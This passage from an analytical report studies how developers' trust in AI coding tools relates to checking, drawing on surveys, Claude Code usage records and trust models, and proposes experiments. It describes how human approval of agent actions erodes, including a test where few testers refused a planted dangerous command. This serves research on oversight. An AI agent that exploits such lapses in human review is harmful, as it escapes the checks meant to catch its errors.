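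Planted errors make consent especially difficult because they seem to depend on secrecy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students built chatbots with a tool that sometimes replaced an answer with a fluent but wrong one, so that researchers could see how the students responded. The students could not turn this feature off, and nothing on the screen showed that it was on. An organisation could instead tell people that some outputs will contain planted errors, without saying which, and reveal each error soon afterwards, before anyone acts on it. People could then object to the practice, and those who accepted it would have a reason to check every output.

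## Do these dynamics appear in real use?

Most experiments on trust last an hour or two and involve a simulated system that participants will never use again. Trust can be studied over a longer period in software development, where programmers have used AI tools at work for several years, survey organisations question them regularly, and some of the tools record what users do.

### Distrust without checking

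Sonar, a company that sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. According to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's recorded history).

These figures conflict less than they seem to with models in which trust drives reliance. According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), developers rated their agreement with each statement on a five-step scale, and both headline figures count only complete agreement as a yes. The 96 percent who did not completely agree that they trusted the code therefore include people who somewhat agreed, as do the 52 percent who did not completely agree that they always checked it.

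At least 48 percent of the sample must have neither trusted the code fully nor always checked it. This is consistent with the earlier illustration, in which checking falls as trust rises and someone with trust of 0.9 checks one output in ten. A conflict would require evidence that the same people came to trust the code less and also checked it less, which a single survey can't provide.

### Developer surveys from 2023 to 2026

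Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. These figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, and the 2026 results page of Stack Overflow (2026):

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
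|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | question changed |
| View AI tools favourably | over 70% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust their accuracy | – | 43% | 33% | question changed |
| Distrust their accuracy | – | 31% | 46% | question changed |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 percentage points while trust fell by 10. Part of the fall may come from a neutral option added to the questionnaire in 2025, which Stack Overflow reports redistributed the answers. But a neutral option should lower both trust and distrust, so it can't explain why distrust rose by 15 points.

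Newcomers could also have lowered overall trust without anyone changing their mind, but they could account for the whole fall only if almost none of them trusted the tools. For every 62 users in 2024, there were 79 in 2025. If 43 percent of the original 62 trusted the tools and none of the 17 newcomers did, overall trust would be 34 percent, close to the 2025 figure.

In the models, trust can fall without reducing use. If people use a tool whenever their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, a developer with self-confidence of 0.6 will keep using it while their trust falls from 0.9 to 0.7. We would expect this fall in people who started with exaggerated hopes and then saw the tool make some errors. But it doesn't explain why more people started using the tools, so something other than rising trust must have led them to start.

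The 2026 Stack Overflow survey can't be used to extend the trend because its answer options differ from those in the 2025 survey. Stack Overflow reports that 87 percent of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent, but the 87 percent includes the 48 percent who chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Someone with that view might well have said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy. Lee and See's definition of trust also involves vulnerability, and a person who verifies every output is hardly vulnerable to its errors.

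The samples are large but not representative. The 2025 survey collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The 2026 survey had 30,903 respondents, of whom 14,304 answered the question about trust. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow finds them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The surveys also don't follow the same people from year to year, so they can't show how anyone's trust changed.

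People who use AI more tend to think better of it. In the survey described in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71 percent of daily users viewed AI at least somewhat positively, compared with 62 percent of all respondents. In a smaller survey described in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47 percent of weekly users and 38 percent of daily users said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI. Experience may raise trust, or people with more trust may use AI more often. The feedback models include both effects, and we can't tell them apart from these figures.

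### What usage records show

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, which can run commands on a developer's computer. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5 to about 9 percent.

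The first trend looks like a growing stock of trust. In a report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets the gradual shift as "a steady accumulation of trust". Anthropic also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so experienced users may simply have had more time to set it up as they like.

The rise could also occur because users who don't approve everything automatically are more likely to quit. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 50 of the other 80 quit before their 750th session. The share who approve everything would rise from 20 to 40 percent without anyone changing their behaviour. This is how the learning trap appears in usage data, because records of experienced users leave out everyone who quit.

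The increase in interruptions may reflect a different way of supervising rather than more supervision, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people check less as their trust grows. A user who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. To tell whether experienced users are complacent, we would need to know how many of the agent's mistakes they missed.

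Many users stay critical. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions with coding agents from outside the companies that make them. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's output. This was true even in "vibe coding", where people leave almost all the code to the agent.

Later records show that the same people can be careful with one kind of request and casual with another. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. A single level of trust in the agent can't explain both figures. Most commands are probably safe, so the 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To judge that, we would need to know whether the 3 percent they reject are the dangerous ones.

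Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command in a test with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Manzey and colleagues found no significant decline in checking between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses, so complacency may take longer to appear than their experiment allowed. But Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and boredom could produce the same decline in refusals without any change in trust. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests with an automated check.

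On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Any later rise in unapproved actions could therefore reflect the new default rather than greater trust.

### Why people rely on systems they don't fully trust

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't necessarily take the same care with actions, such as deleting files, that may leave no trace in the code.

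Some of their results fit a model in which trust drives reliance. In 48 of the researchers' 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review. Differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1 percent. Laboratory studies also find large differences between individuals. The remaining 70.3 percent of the variation was unexplained, though some of it may come from people trusting agents with some tasks more than others.

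Wu and colleagues found that 70 percent of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. If hearing about failures lowered trust as much as seeing them first-hand, the developers who knew of incidents should have been less likely to approve actions this way. Hearing that an agent leaked someone else's password may have little effect on a developer whose own agent has never done so. The study relied on self-reported behaviour and did not measure trust.

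Workload is one likely reason for the gap between trust and checking. In Sonar's survey, 59 percent of developers said reviewing, testing and correcting AI output took moderate or substantial effort, and 38 percent said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce.

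The cost of checking can make it sensible to skip checks on work that people distrust. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and always finds the error if there is one. It saves time on average only if:

(1 − *T*) × cost of an error > cost of checking

When trust is 0.95, checking is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 100 minutes. When trust is 0.90, the threshold falls to 50 minutes. Under a tight deadline, when a minute now is worth two later, the threshold at 0.90 returns to 100 minutes. Trust still affects reliance under this rule, but a deadline can offset a large change in trust.

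Low stakes have a similar effect, and some developers seem to take stakes into account. Only 20 percent of those who answered Stack Overflow's survey used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems already in live use. But stakes can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues found that developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. The person who skips the check also often doesn't bear the consequences of the error. *AI Debt* lists judges, teachers, reviewers and clients among those who have to correct other people's unverified output.

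Employer pressure could explain why people use tools they distrust, though probably not in every case. Across the ten most popular tools in Sonar's survey, 35 percent of developers used personal accounts rather than employer-approved ones. At least some of them were presumably acting on their own initiative.

These causes require different changes to the models:

| Cause of the gap | What the model would need | Consequence for trust |
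|---|---|---|
| Workload and deadlines | A cost of checking that varies from day to day | Busy people miss more failures, so a debt can grow even if they started out sceptical |
| Employer pressure | A level of use that doesn't depend on trust | People can't lock themselves out, but they can still stop checking |
| Low stakes per item | A different threshold for each kind of task | People learn most about the tasks they bother to check |
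| A poor measure of trust | Better questions, and perhaps no change to the model | The gap may be smaller than it looks |

The last row may account for much of the gap. Hoff and Bashir (2015), as described by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, distinguish three kinds of trust. *Dispositional* trust is what a person brings to automation in general, *situational* trust depends on circumstances such as workload, and *learned* trust comes from experience with a particular system. A developer asked about "AI tools" may report a general attitude, while their decision to accept a suggestion depends on what they have learned about the particular tool.

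### How much can the laboratory evidence support?

The studies behind the models measure learned trust in one system, but only briefly and in small groups, often of students with little to lose from an error. An experienced Claude Code user, by contrast, may have completed 750 sessions on work that matters to them.

Another difficulty is that some surveys, like most laboratory ratings, measure trust on scales that can't be compared directly with reliability. For example, DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, asks developers how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code in the past three months. The answers listed in its *Survey Questions* run from "not at all" to "a great deal".

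Repeated questions may also change the trust they are meant to measure. Someone who has to rate an aid after every trial will probably watch it more closely than a busy developer would. They may also stay close to their previous rating to seem consistent, which would look like inertia in an equation fitted to the ratings. The coefficient of 0.57 on previous trust in the pasteurisation plant could partly reflect this habit. Researchers could test this by asking one group after every trial and another only at the end. Physiological signals such as brain activity or skin conductance avoid repeated questions, but Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that the meaning of these signals depends heavily on the task.

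Even perfect ratings might not identify the right model, because different models can produce nearly the same curve. Suppose a person starts with trust of 0.50 in a system that is right 80 percent of the time, sees every result and gives successes and failures equal weight. The simple rule moves trust by 6.7 percent of each error. The Beta model starts with evidence equivalent to five successes and five failures. Average trust would develop like this:

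| Uses | Simple rule | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 20 more, after reliability falls to 50% | 0.57 | 0.73 |

For the first 100 uses, the models' predictions never differ by much more than 0.04, which is less than the Beta model's typical error of 0.072 in the drone study. They differ clearly only when reliability changes, so experiments with constant reliability, which are the easiest to run, are poor at showing which model is right.

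The level at which trust settles can be just as ambiguous. Trust near 0.8 could come from a well-calibrated user who sees every result of an 80 percent reliable system and weighs them equally. It could also come from a user with a trust debt, who has a strong negativity bias but misses many of the failures of a 70 percent reliable system. In the earlier illustration, that user's trust settles at 0.78. To distinguish the two, researchers have to record what people check as well as how they rate the system.

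### Systems that change before trust can settle

Companies replace AI models every few months, so users' trust in any one version may never settle. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares such tools to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so that the cook would have to relearn it every time.

Whether trust has time to settle depends more on the number of uses than on the number of months. Suppose a version lasts 15 weeks and each use closes, on average, 3 percent of the remaining gap between a user's trust and its settled level. Someone who uses it once a week closes about 37 percent of the initial gap. Someone who uses it ten times every working day, or 750 times in total, closes practically all of it. The settled level may therefore describe the trust of heavy users well but that of occasional users badly.

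Even heavy users can't learn the rate of serious errors from personal experience alone. If a version makes a serious error once in 1,000 outputs, someone who uses it 750 times before the next version arrives has about a 47 percent chance of never seeing one. Their trust can still settle in that time, based on ordinary results.

It is also unclear how much people's experience with an old version should count after an update. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, announcing an update raised trust although it had no effect on the AI's accuracy. Regular updates could therefore lead people to drop an outdated bad opinion, but also to disregard failures that persist in the new version.

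Many people also use several systems at once, which the models rarely include. In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 73.8 percent used at least three agents. Someone who gives up on one agent can switch to another instead of returning to manual work, so a lock-out may do them less harm. But people who use several agents also see fewer results from each, and may blame all of them when one fails.

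### An experiment that could detect hysteresis

Surveys and usage records cannot show whether trust has two stable levels, because people's histories differ in too many ways. An experiment could control those histories. Participants would complete many short tasks that they get right about 70 percent of the time on their own. On each task they could choose whether to use an automated tool, and they would see its answer only if they used it. Correct answers would earn them enough money to matter.

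The tool's reliability would start at 45 percent, rise slowly to 95 percent and then fall slowly back. For a second group, it would start at 95 percent, fall and then rise. The experimenter would record how often people used the tool at each level of reliability, and occasionally ask how many of its next 100 answers they expected to be right. If use at 80 percent reliability depends on whether reliability is rising or falling, the graph of use against reliability forms a loop.

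Ordinary lag also produces a loop, so a loop alone isn't enough to establish hysteresis. Suppose people see every result and their trust moves 3 percent of the way toward each one. If reliability changes by 50 percentage points over 250 uses, their trust at a given reliability will be about 0.13 higher on the way down than on the way up. If the same change takes 500 uses, the difference shrinks to about 0.07. A loop caused by lag keeps shrinking as the change slows, while hysteresis should leave a loop even when the change is very slow.

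Chance complicates this comparison. In Gao and Lee's model, random variation eventually brings many locked-out operators back, and a slower experiment gives it more time to do so. Three further features would help:

- After the second group's tool returns to 95 percent, its reliability should stay there for several hundred tasks, to see whether people who stopped using it come back.
- Half of the participants should see the tool's answers even when they don't use it. If hidden results cause the lock-out, these people should return sooner.
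- The analysis should follow individuals, because a group average can change smoothly even if each person switches abruptly.

No published study appears to have combined all of this. In the 300-trial experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, reliability changed slowly but in only one direction for each group, and the aid's recommendation appeared on every trial. The operators in Gao and Lee's data could choose manual control, but could not avoid the automation for more than one trial.

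A company could run a simpler test on its former users. When it releases a better version of its product, it could offer a free trial to a randomly chosen half of them and nothing to the other half. If many of the first group were still using the product months later and few of the second had returned, that would be strong evidence that former users had stayed away because they couldn't see the improvement.
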